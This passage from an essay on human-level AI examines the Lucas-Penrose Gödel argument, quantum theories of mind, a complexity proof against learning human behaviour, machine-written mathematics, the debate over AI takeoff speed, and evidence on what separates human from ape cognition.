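3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the person's mind isn't that machine.
5. The same argument works against any other machine that anyone proposes.

Adding G to the machine's axioms makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that even a rule that adds infinitely many Gödel sentences leaves another one out. Lucas claims only that minds are better than any given machine in this one respect, not that they are better than machines in general.

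### Whether people know that they are consistent

The problem is the claim that a person can see that G is true. The reasoning above shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true. S also contains a proof of that conditional, so the machine can reach the same conclusion. To conclude that G is true, the person needs to know that S is consistent.

It may be easy to know that a simple system is consistent. But if S is supposed to describe the person, they have to know that all their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove their own consistency either.

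One of Lucas's replies was that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. An inconsistent machine, he argued, would assert anything, even that we live on Mars, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. But a machine could contain a contradiction that it never used, or reason by a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians can prove a system consistent by using assumptions from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. But those assumptions might themselves be inconsistent, and people can't step outside all of their own reasoning to check.

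Lucas suggested as a last resort that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Perhaps we do, but the assumption could still be false.

### Whether people can find their own Gödel sentence

Even someone sure of their own consistency would need to know which sentence to assert. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires fully understanding the system. If the mind is a machine, its specification could be too complicated for anyone to grasp. People would then have a Gödel sentence that they could never identify, let alone see to be true.

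Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help him construct the Gödel sentence. Suppose neuroscientists handed him a printout of several trillion lines and told him that it described his mathematical reasoning. With a computer's help he could write down its Gödel sentence, but to know that the sentence was true, he would also have to know that the printout contained no contradiction. Being told that it described his reasoning would settle this only if he already knew that his reasoning was consistent.

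Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem in 1951. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the second possibility, and so believed that minds surpass machines. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, cites Gödel on the other side, because Gödel didn't think his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind. These readings are compatible, since Gödel could believe that every mathematical problem is solvable without thinking he had proved it.

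### Whether fallible reasoners escape

Gödel's theorem applies to a system whose every output is a theorem, but neither people nor most machines are like that. Turing noted that a machine that draws conclusions from experience must be expected to reach some wrong ones. Its circuits follow fixed rules, but its statements needn't form a consistent system, so the theorem doesn't stop it from correctly asserting its own Gödel sentence.

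Mathematicians make mistakes too. The critic Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map had a flaw that nobody found until 1890. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that what matters is the set of truths that mathematicians regard as "unassailable". McDermott found this too vague, since it's hard to tell whether a belief belongs to the set except by waiting to see whether anyone overturns it.

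No machine can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop running. But a machine allowed to revise its answer could start with "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program stopped. Its last answer would always be right, although nobody could be sure that a "no" was its last answer. If mathematicians reach the truth by correcting one another over the years, they may be doing something similar by computation.

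Penrose's 1994 book has a subtler argument, which Chalmers summarised in 1995. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F, is also sound. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but F′ can't prove it. This contradicts the supposition, which implies that F′ contains everything I can know. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning.

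But the contradiction depends on two assumptions: that F captures my reasoning, and that I know my reasoning is sound. Either could be the false one. Chalmers rejected the second and argued that it leads to a contradiction even without the first.

Most scholars reject the argument, according to the Wikipedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". Krajewski offers general theorems against it, one of which implies that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to people is inconsistent. These objections show that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the mind being a machine, but they don't prove that it is one.

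### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose also proposed a physical basis for what he thinks computers lack. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it lies in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states. Penrose thinks that when such a combination collapses into a single state in the brain, the outcome is neither random nor the result of any algorithm.

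Quantum effects alone would not make human thought uncomputable. An ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, although this may take impractically long, so a brain that was a quantum computer would still be a kind of computer. Penrose's argument therefore requires new physics that no computer could simulate, and nobody has observed any.

Penrose's theory also requires delicate quantum states to survive in living tissue. Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too hot for this and that its proteins are too floppy, because they can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a quantum combination in a microtubule would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too short to affect neurons, which work on a scale of milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated a time hundreds of millions of times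 longer, which is still under a millisecond without further protection.

Klein's other objection would apply even if the quantum states lasted. Penrose suggested that microtubules could alter the strength of the connections between neurons, but Klein found no account of a change to those connections that quantum processes could make but ordinary chemistry couldn't. Penrose also accepts that neurons fire in a non-quantum way, which limits how far any quantum effect could spread through the brain.

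Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to believe in this new physics. If Penrose were right about both, digital computers could not reproduce human thought, but Chalmers's reply would still apply, because someone might build another kind of machine that used the same physics to do so.

### A proof that learning to be human is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is computation but deny that anyone could create it by training a machine on data. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

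They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in various situations. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The program must fit in a limited amount of memory, but she needs only a reasonable chance of finding one that does what a person might do slightly more often than random choice would.

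More exactly, let *s* be a situation described by *n* binary digits, *B* the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that people might show in *s*. Ingenia needs a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of choosing at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny and can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

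Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. With such growth, solving the problem soon takes impractically long. For example, when *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, but 2 to the power *n* is more than 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. You are given examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either a small, fast program can predict every label or no small program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no efficient method can do this, on the usual assumption that a large class of notoriously hard problems has no efficient solution.

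Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method. She could feed it the examples from the puzzle as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If she tried many times and no program beat chance, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so she can't have an efficient method.

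Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best, wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They draw the same conclusion about particular abilities such as language and reasoning.

### The assumption about the data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in a step the proof depends on, which is feeding the method examples "as if they were human behaviour". The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, but human behaviour is much more orderly. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly follow grammar when they write. A method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle.

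Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things machines can do. Every step still works if we replace human behaviour with pictures labelled as darker or lighter than a medium grey, so the proof would imply that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. It would also imply that no machine could learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, though programs did this better than a trained person in 2015.

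If the data can follow any pattern, van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the data are human behaviour, the researchers would need to show that human behaviour contains one of the hard patterns, and they haven't. Giving Ingenia perfect data doesn't help, because requiring her to handle every possible pattern may make her task much harder than the real one.

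One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including those that produce secret codes, so human behaviour would contain patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would be part of the behaviour, and that a machine given those steps might learn the task easily. Without the steps, the task is unreasonable, because nobody could predict a message encoded with a secret random key. A machine's failure to do so would hardly show that it fell short of people.

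Real learning methods also inherently favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed for images, and perhaps some design suits human behaviour equally well. Nobody has proved that such a design exists, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

A theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) illustrates how much depends on which tasks are allowed. If an agent can be tested on any mixture of tasks, its lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task, because the mixture could consist entirely of that task. A machine that scores 99% on a thousand tasks and zero on one more would therefore have a guaranteed score of zero, as would nearly any person if the list of tasks were long enough.

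Even a repaired proof would leave human parity possible, because it would be about machines that behave like people, and parity only requires machines to perform as well as people. For example, the version of AlphaGo that easily beat its predecessor learned by playing against itself, without imitating human games. Van Rooij and colleagues may have a good point about using language models as models of the human mind, but whether those models can do people's work is a separate question.

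### What machine-written mathematics changes

Lucas and Penrose thought they had found a human advantage in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service.

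Little of that work seems to have needed human guidance. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks earlier used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

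The most famous claims remain unconfirmed, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to an algebra question open since the 1940s. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The panel had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI didn't publish the ones it used here.

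The best evidence comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Anyone can rerun a published check, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the logic. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and Lean can't determine whether a result is new or important.

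The remaining results need ordinary review, which can take years. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it has revised fourteen others. These seventeen are about 2% of the total, but the final error rate could be much higher, because most of the manuscripts have probably had few close readers.

If even a modest share of the results are correct and new, it will be hard to argue that machines never originate anything. Critics can still say that the model built on human work, and some mathematicians have asked OpenAI to acknowledge that work properly. But Turing had already asked who could be certain that their own original ideas didn't grow from what others had taught them.

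The results don't refute Penrose, however. By Gödel's theorem, every consistent system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, but each system also has infinitely many theorems, most of which no person has ever proved. Every result with a Lean proof is a theorem of Lean's formal system, so a program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually reach it, though it would take far too long to be useful. Penrose's argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine finding a new proof in three hours, impressive as that is.

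The same is true of human mathematics, which is a problem for Penrose. Mathematicians could derive nearly everything they have published from one standard list of axioms, so a similar program would eventually list those theorems too. The special human ability would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in choosing the axioms or recognising that they are consistent. Penrose could accept this, but the ability would then matter much less to mathematicians' daily work than his argument suggests.

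No list of achievements can settle whether human thought can be computed, because a machine could in principle produce any finite list. The philosopher David Boyer made this objection to Lucas in 1983, noting that a person produces only a finite amount in a lifetime. Lucas replied that the issue was what a living mind could still go on to do. The argument from Gödel would matter for human parity only if some task required people to know for certain that their own reasoning was consistent, and it is hard to think of a job that requires this.

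## Whether one ingredient separates humans from other apes

Human intelligence might depend on one simple trick that nobody has found yet, even if a computer could reproduce all of human thought. This is the first of the four senses of "secret sauce", and the main argument for it comes from evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft.

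Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small change to an ape's brain unlocked general intelligence. An AI project might cross the same threshold, after which its systems would improve more in a year than in the previous ten years. That discontinuity would contradict the premise that progress is steady. The argument is separate from Yudkowsky's claim about the village idiot and Einstein, because it concerns the gap between apes and people, however wide the range among people is.

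### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered the argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He accepts that human abilities grew abruptly but thinks this happened because evolution hadn't been selecting for the abilities that mattered. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building on what earlier generations knew, so simple changes could still have made chimpanzees much better at these things. Similarly, a town that has never cared about chess may improve enormously in the year it opens a club, because it can make easy gains that a town with a good club has already made.

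Christiano adds that natural selection doesn't favour a trait for benefits that would come only later, and that it acts mainly on individuals. An ape that teaches its neighbours a better way to find food helps its rivals' offspring as well as its own, so teaching may do little to spread the teacher's genes even though it benefits the group.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along. If a simple change would make AI much more useful, Christiano expects someone to find it early, while the systems are still weak and the change makes only a modest difference. So he expects usefulness to grow without a large jump.

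Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

### Yudkowsky's answer and Ngo's doubts

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the jump matters because it shows what kinds of mind are possible. Selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power stations. Since natural selection can't have added many genes in the time available, he concludes that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Developers could come across a similar change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

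Yudkowsky also argued that a nearly finished design can be much less useful than the finished one, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, only about one neutron remains for every 22,000 at the start after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001 instead, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. He expects a similar threshold when AI systems become able to improve themselves.

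The example shows that a tiny change can have an enormous effect, but the effect need not be a surprise. The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 measured how close it was to sustaining a chain reaction as they added material, so they knew roughly how large the reactor had to be. Anyone who measured only its power output would have seen almost nothing until the end. Whether an AI threshold would surprise people likewise depends on whether they had found the right thing to measure.

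Yudkowsky conceded that current training methods might take a smoother path than evolution did, because they learn huge numbers of shallow patterns. He thought developers could still find the deeper design later.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divides Christiano's reply into two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He puts the probability of the first at 50% and of the second at 30%. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be only 15%. But Ngo says these numbers are very rough, and the exercise made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Christiano's reply could also hold if developers missed some improvements, as long as they didn't miss the most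 important ones for long.

Ngo has three reasons to doubt that developers will find the important improvements early. They have overlooked good ideas before, as when the field lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They also don't understand in detail how their trained networks work, so they are more likely to miss an important insight. And they may not be able to train for exactly the abilities they want. If they train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that general intelligence follows, they are in much the same position as evolution.

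A late discovery could also have a larger effect than an early one. Suppose an insight doubles what each unit of computing power can achieve. It would add the equivalent of 10 units to a project that has 10, and 1,000 units to a project that has 1,000. Ngo thinks insights and computing power increasingly multiply each other in this way, though he is very uncertain.

However, one of Ngo's own footnotes supports Christiano. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so one serious weakness can make its other abilities worthless, but an AI system with a serious weakness can still be useful if a person covers for it. This already seems to be happening, since many firms use AI even though it can't yet do most whole jobs. Christiano was therefore right that partly capable systems would be useful. But Yudkowsky had allowed that companies might make money from AI before it crossed a threshold,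 so the commercial record can't settle whether there is one ahead.

### Three times as many neurons

The human brain is not unusual among primate brains in the number and size of its cells, though one might expect it to be if a new design made people intelligent. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, staining the neurons' nuclei and counting a sample. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans, compared with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

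Primates pack neurons more efficiently than most other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) reports that neurons in other mammals get larger as the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gains more of them. The mass of the cortex in those mammals is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.69, while in primates, whose neurons stay nearly the same size, the power is only 1.09. Ten times as many neurons therefore make the cortex about 49 times as heavy in other mammals but only about 12 times as heavy in primates.

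Azevedo and colleagues (2009) applied the scaling rules for rodents and primates to a brain with 100 billion neurons. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tons. A primate brain would weigh 1.45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 73 kilograms, which is close to a real person. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, in both its cells and its energy use, in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012).

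The well-known human figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, a sample compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. But even 61 billion is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees.

A few genetic changes might be enough to produce such a difference. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes laboratory-grown tissue in which one phase of division in the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. It suggests that small changes in gene regulation prolong brain growth before birth and let these cells divide more times before they start making neurons. If each extra round of division doubled the final number of neurons,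 fewer than two extra rounds would raise it from 28 billion to 86 billion. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that few genes were involved, but those genes could simply have produced more of the same kind of brain.

Neuron counts don't fully explain intelligence. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. People have about 16 billion cortical neurons, so cortical counts match the difference in intelligence better than total counts do. However, Mortensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, cortical counts also varied by 100%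 or more between people in each of three studies, yet nobody considers the people with the lowest counts to be halfway between humans and chimpanzees in intelligence.

The timing is hard to explain too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and early members already had brains about as large as ours. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Large brains may have been necessary for civilisation, but they clearly weren't enough to produce it quickly.

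### Four candidates for the missing ingredient

Many psychologists and linguists have looked for a particular mental ability that separates humans from other apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), review the main proposals and find partial versions of each proposed ability in other species.

One proposal is recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind, as when the sentence "It is raining" becomes part of "Mary thinks that it is raining". Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in 2002 that recursion might be the only part of language unique to humans. In 2004 Fitch and Hauser played strings of syllables, some in a female voice (A) and some in a male voice (B), to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Monkeys that had grown used to alternating strings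 such as ABAB noticed when a string broke the pattern, but those that had grown used to strings such as AABB, in which a run of As comes before an equal number of Bs, did not.

The second pattern is harder because the listener has to match the number of Bs to the number of As. A listener can do this by counting, without recursion, so such tests are hard to interpret. In a later experiment, American adults and children and Amazonian adults learned sequences of symbols and tended to extend them to new symbols in a nested way. Macaques did so only after extra training, while birds of the crow family did at least as well as the macaques. People also have trouble with nesting, as in the sentence "The cat the dog the boy owned chased ran away".

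Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that only humans can reason about relations between relations. In the usual test, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose between another identical pair and a mismatched pair. The new shapes are all unfamiliar, so the animal has to match the relation of sameness rather than the shapes themselves. Young children and apes often fail, but chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" tend to succeed, and crows have passed versions of the test. Learning a token doesn't change the design of a chimpanzee's brain, so it presumably makes an existing ability easier to use.

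Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or want, is another candidate. In the classic test, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. By about the age of five, most children correctly say that he will look for it in the cupboard. Apes can't answer this question, but in 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed them films in which a man saw an actor in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man left, and the actor moved away. When the man returned, most of the apes that looked at a haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen the actor.

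Looking in the right place doesn't show that apes understand beliefs as five-year-olds do, because it is easier than explaining somebody's mistake. But children's understanding of beliefs may not be a separate module. Among children aged three to five, the ability to combine several relations, measured on tasks unrelated to minds, accounted for 80% of the improvement with age on tests of understanding beliefs. The correlation doesn't prove that one ability causes the other, since many things improve between three and five.

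The psychologist Michael Tomasello has emphasised shared attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. In one test, an experimenter hides food under one of several cups and points to the right cup. Infants understand the gesture by about 14 months, while chimpanzees often choose at random. But dogs are good at this test, so following a pointing finger can't be enough to produce human intelligence.

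### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Tomasello also took part in the best-known broad comparison, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution and following a person's gaze, the children got 74% right, and the two ape species between 33% and 36%.

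This suggests that young children aren't much better than apes at understanding the physical world, but are already much better at learning from people. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans had evolved special social skills for acquiring culture. Critics objected that the experimenters were all human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also grown up among people who talked, pointed and gave demonstrations, which gave them practice in the skills being tested.

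### A larger general capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the search for a special ability is a mistake. The theories can't all be right about which ability sets humans apart, and a theory that explains grammar doesn't obviously explain toolmaking or mathematics. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose instead that humans simply have a greater information capacity, meaning the brain can store more information in a given time and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning.

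They predict that other animals will have some success at every supposedly unique human skill, and that humans will do measurably better even at basic tests of learning and memory. They also predict that a small increase in capacity will sometimes produce a new kind of ability.

The evidence above fits the first prediction, as does the fact that chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool. But this is a weak test, because any theory in which human abilities evolved from those of earlier apes also predicts partial versions in our relatives.

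The second prediction has more specific support. In experiments on picking the odd object out of three, children aged three to five needed an average of 203 trials to reach 90% accuracy. Chimpanzees needed 2,208, about eleven times as many, and monkeys needed 3,508. In the 1960s experiment described earlier, chimpanzees took less than twice as many trials as slightly older children, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on how researchers run the test. On a sequence task, people needed 30 trials to reach 90% and macaques needed 400. Memories also fade about three times as fast in monkeys as in people.

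Chimpanzees can do about as well as humans on some tasks. In one experiment, numerals flashed on a screen and the chimpanzees had to touch their positions in order. After a year of practice, their scores with five numerals were generally within the human range. With six, they got 65% right, while people got 80%.

Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate the third prediction with the pattern ABAB. A learner who can remember only three items sees ABA, which could continue in many ways. A learner who can remember four sees that AB has occurred twice and can replace the list with the rule "repeat AB". The learner can also use the rule to continue the sequence, which a memorised list doesn't allow.

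They tested this idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For very short sequences, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner would do best to memorise them. Shorter programs appeared only when the model could remember more than four or five items. For example, "repeat ABB three times" describes the nine items of ABBABBABB. A small increase in memory can therefore allow a learner to understand a sequence instead of memorising it.

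The theory also gives a plausible account of how apes learn language. In one project, a child and a bonobo had similar training with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water, so it understood something about word order. But it had trouble with requests for two things, such as peas and sweet potatoes. Together, these results suggest a shortage of memory more than a complete lack of grammar.

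However, the model's threshold doesn't separate humans from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could remember five numerals, which should be enough to notice that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi can answer that relating four items to one another takes more capacity than remembering them, but then they need a separate way to measure that capacity. They acknowledge that measuring it directly is difficult. If researchers infer an animal's capacity from the reasoning tests it passes, they can't also use that capacity to explain why it passes them.

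Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computer memory. If a computer's working memory grows too slowly as its inputs get longer, it can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states, which excludes unlimited nesting. If the memory grows faster, the computer can recognise more kinds of pattern. The theorem shows that a difference in the amount of memory can produce a difference in kind, but it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Every brain has a fixed maximum memory, so by this standard humans and chimpanzees belong in the same class.

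Herrmann's results are also hard to explain by a general advantage, which should have put the children ahead on physical tasks as well as social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that social learning needs more capacity because the learner has to keep up with someone else. Researchers could test this by making the demonstrations slower or shorter. Apes should catch up with the children if memory is the problem, but most of the gap should remain if apes lack an ability specific to learning from others.

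### What people know because others knew it

Another explanation attributes most of the difference to accumulated culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people on their own aren't especially good at surviving, and that our species depends on knowledge built up over many generations. He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't inherited the method for safely preparing nardoo, a local fern they ate.

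A small improvement in copying can greatly increase how long knowledge lasts. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, then

average number of attempts up to and including the first failure = 1 / (1 − *p*)

This is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Ngo uses the same effect to argue that culture may suddenly become worthwhile once a species is good enough at other things. But some skills are harder to copy than others, so a species that slowly got better at copying might acquire skills one at a time, without a sudden jump in the total.

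Culture explains the long delay before farming better than brain size does. Knowledge has to accumulate before anyone can build on it, and larger populations have more people to invent things and remember them. Culture can also improve individual thinking, as the tokens for "same" did for the chimpanzees. As a group's knowledge grows, natural selection should increasingly favour members who learn it well, which would let the group accumulate more.

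But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people still don't learn as children do, even with intensive teaching. Something in the human brain has to make this learning possible. Kevin Laland and Amanda Seed concluded in a 2021 review, *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, that no single trait unique to humans explains our intelligence. In their view, people are unusually good at many things, and these abilities strengthen one another. This account seems to me to fit the experiments best, although a theory of many interacting abilities is harder to refute than a theory about one.

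### Threshold, scale or culture in AI

A single ingredient separating humans from other apes would be the best reason to expect AI to jump at the human level. The experiments count against the simplest version of that idea, in which humans have an ability that other species lack entirely, because every candidate so far has turned up in some form in another species. Abilities that come in degrees could still have a threshold in their effects, as with the reactor. But AI developers would then have partial versions to study before the threshold, which nobody had while apes were evolving.

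If general capacity separates humans from other apes, enlarging AI models should keep improving them, and they should occasionally improve suddenly on a task that needs several things at once. The dispute over emergent abilities concerns sudden gains like these. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that in speech recognition, chess and computer vision, simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs that specialists had tailored to each problem.

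However, the particular threshold in their model is no obstacle to current AI, because language models can take in many thousands of words at a time and passed the four-item limit long ago. A threefold increase in size isn't unusual for them either. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2, which is more than four triplings. An artificial network's adjustable numbers aren't equivalent to neurons, so we can't use the ratio between human and chimpanzee brain sizes to work out how much larger a model needs to be, or conclude from this growth that models have passed the point at which apes became human.

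The cultural explanation weakens the analogy most. Apes had no large stock of knowledge to learn from, so the stock and the ability to learn from it had to grow together. A language model gets much of that knowledge at the start of training, and developers have selected models for their ability to use it from the beginning. If culture caused much of the human jump, models have already received much of the benefit, and there is less reason to expect a similar jump when they reach human level.

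In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI. Animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, because genes don't record it, but culture let humans pass on what they learned. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because it stores what the model learns in the model itself, which developers can copy exactly.

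Text doesn't contain all of human culture, though. People learn many skills by practising them or by watching others, and often can't write down what they know. Models may therefore remain weak at some kinds of work even after training on all available text.

AI progress could also jump later, when AI systems start adding to the knowledge from which their successors learn. Machines can share a discovery far more accurately than people can teach a skill, so machine knowledge might grow much faster than human culture did. It might also accumulate mistakes if nobody checks it. Developers could detect this change as it approached, unlike a hidden trick in the brain's design, because they can measure how much of their research and training material comes from AI and whether it makes the next model better.

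## Whether human-level ability requires consciousness

People are conscious and machines perhaps are not, which might give people an advantage that doesn't come from a hidden trick or the size of their brains. Consciousness here means felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache. A stone presumably has none. Intelligence means success at tasks. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where intelligence concerns what a system does and consciousness concerns whether it has any experience.

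Discussions of machine consciousness often mix up three questions: whether a machine can be conscious, whether scaling would make it conscious, and whether it must be conscious to match human performance. Only the third bears directly on human parity, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. A conscious machine might still perform badly, since mice are presumably conscious but can't play chess.

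Seth thinks people expect consciousness to come with greater ability because humans have both, and that fluent language strengthens the impression. People say a language model "hallucinates" when it makes something up, although hallucination is a kind of experience. He prefers "confabulates", which describes only what the model does. Few people thought chess programs began to feel something when they beat Kasparov, and it isn't obvious why outperforming people at more tasks should be different.

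### Why a computer might feel nothing

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against conscious computers in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. He later said the same of consciousness.

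Critics usually reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. But perhaps his head would then contain a second mind that did understand it, which sounds absurd but is not obviously false.

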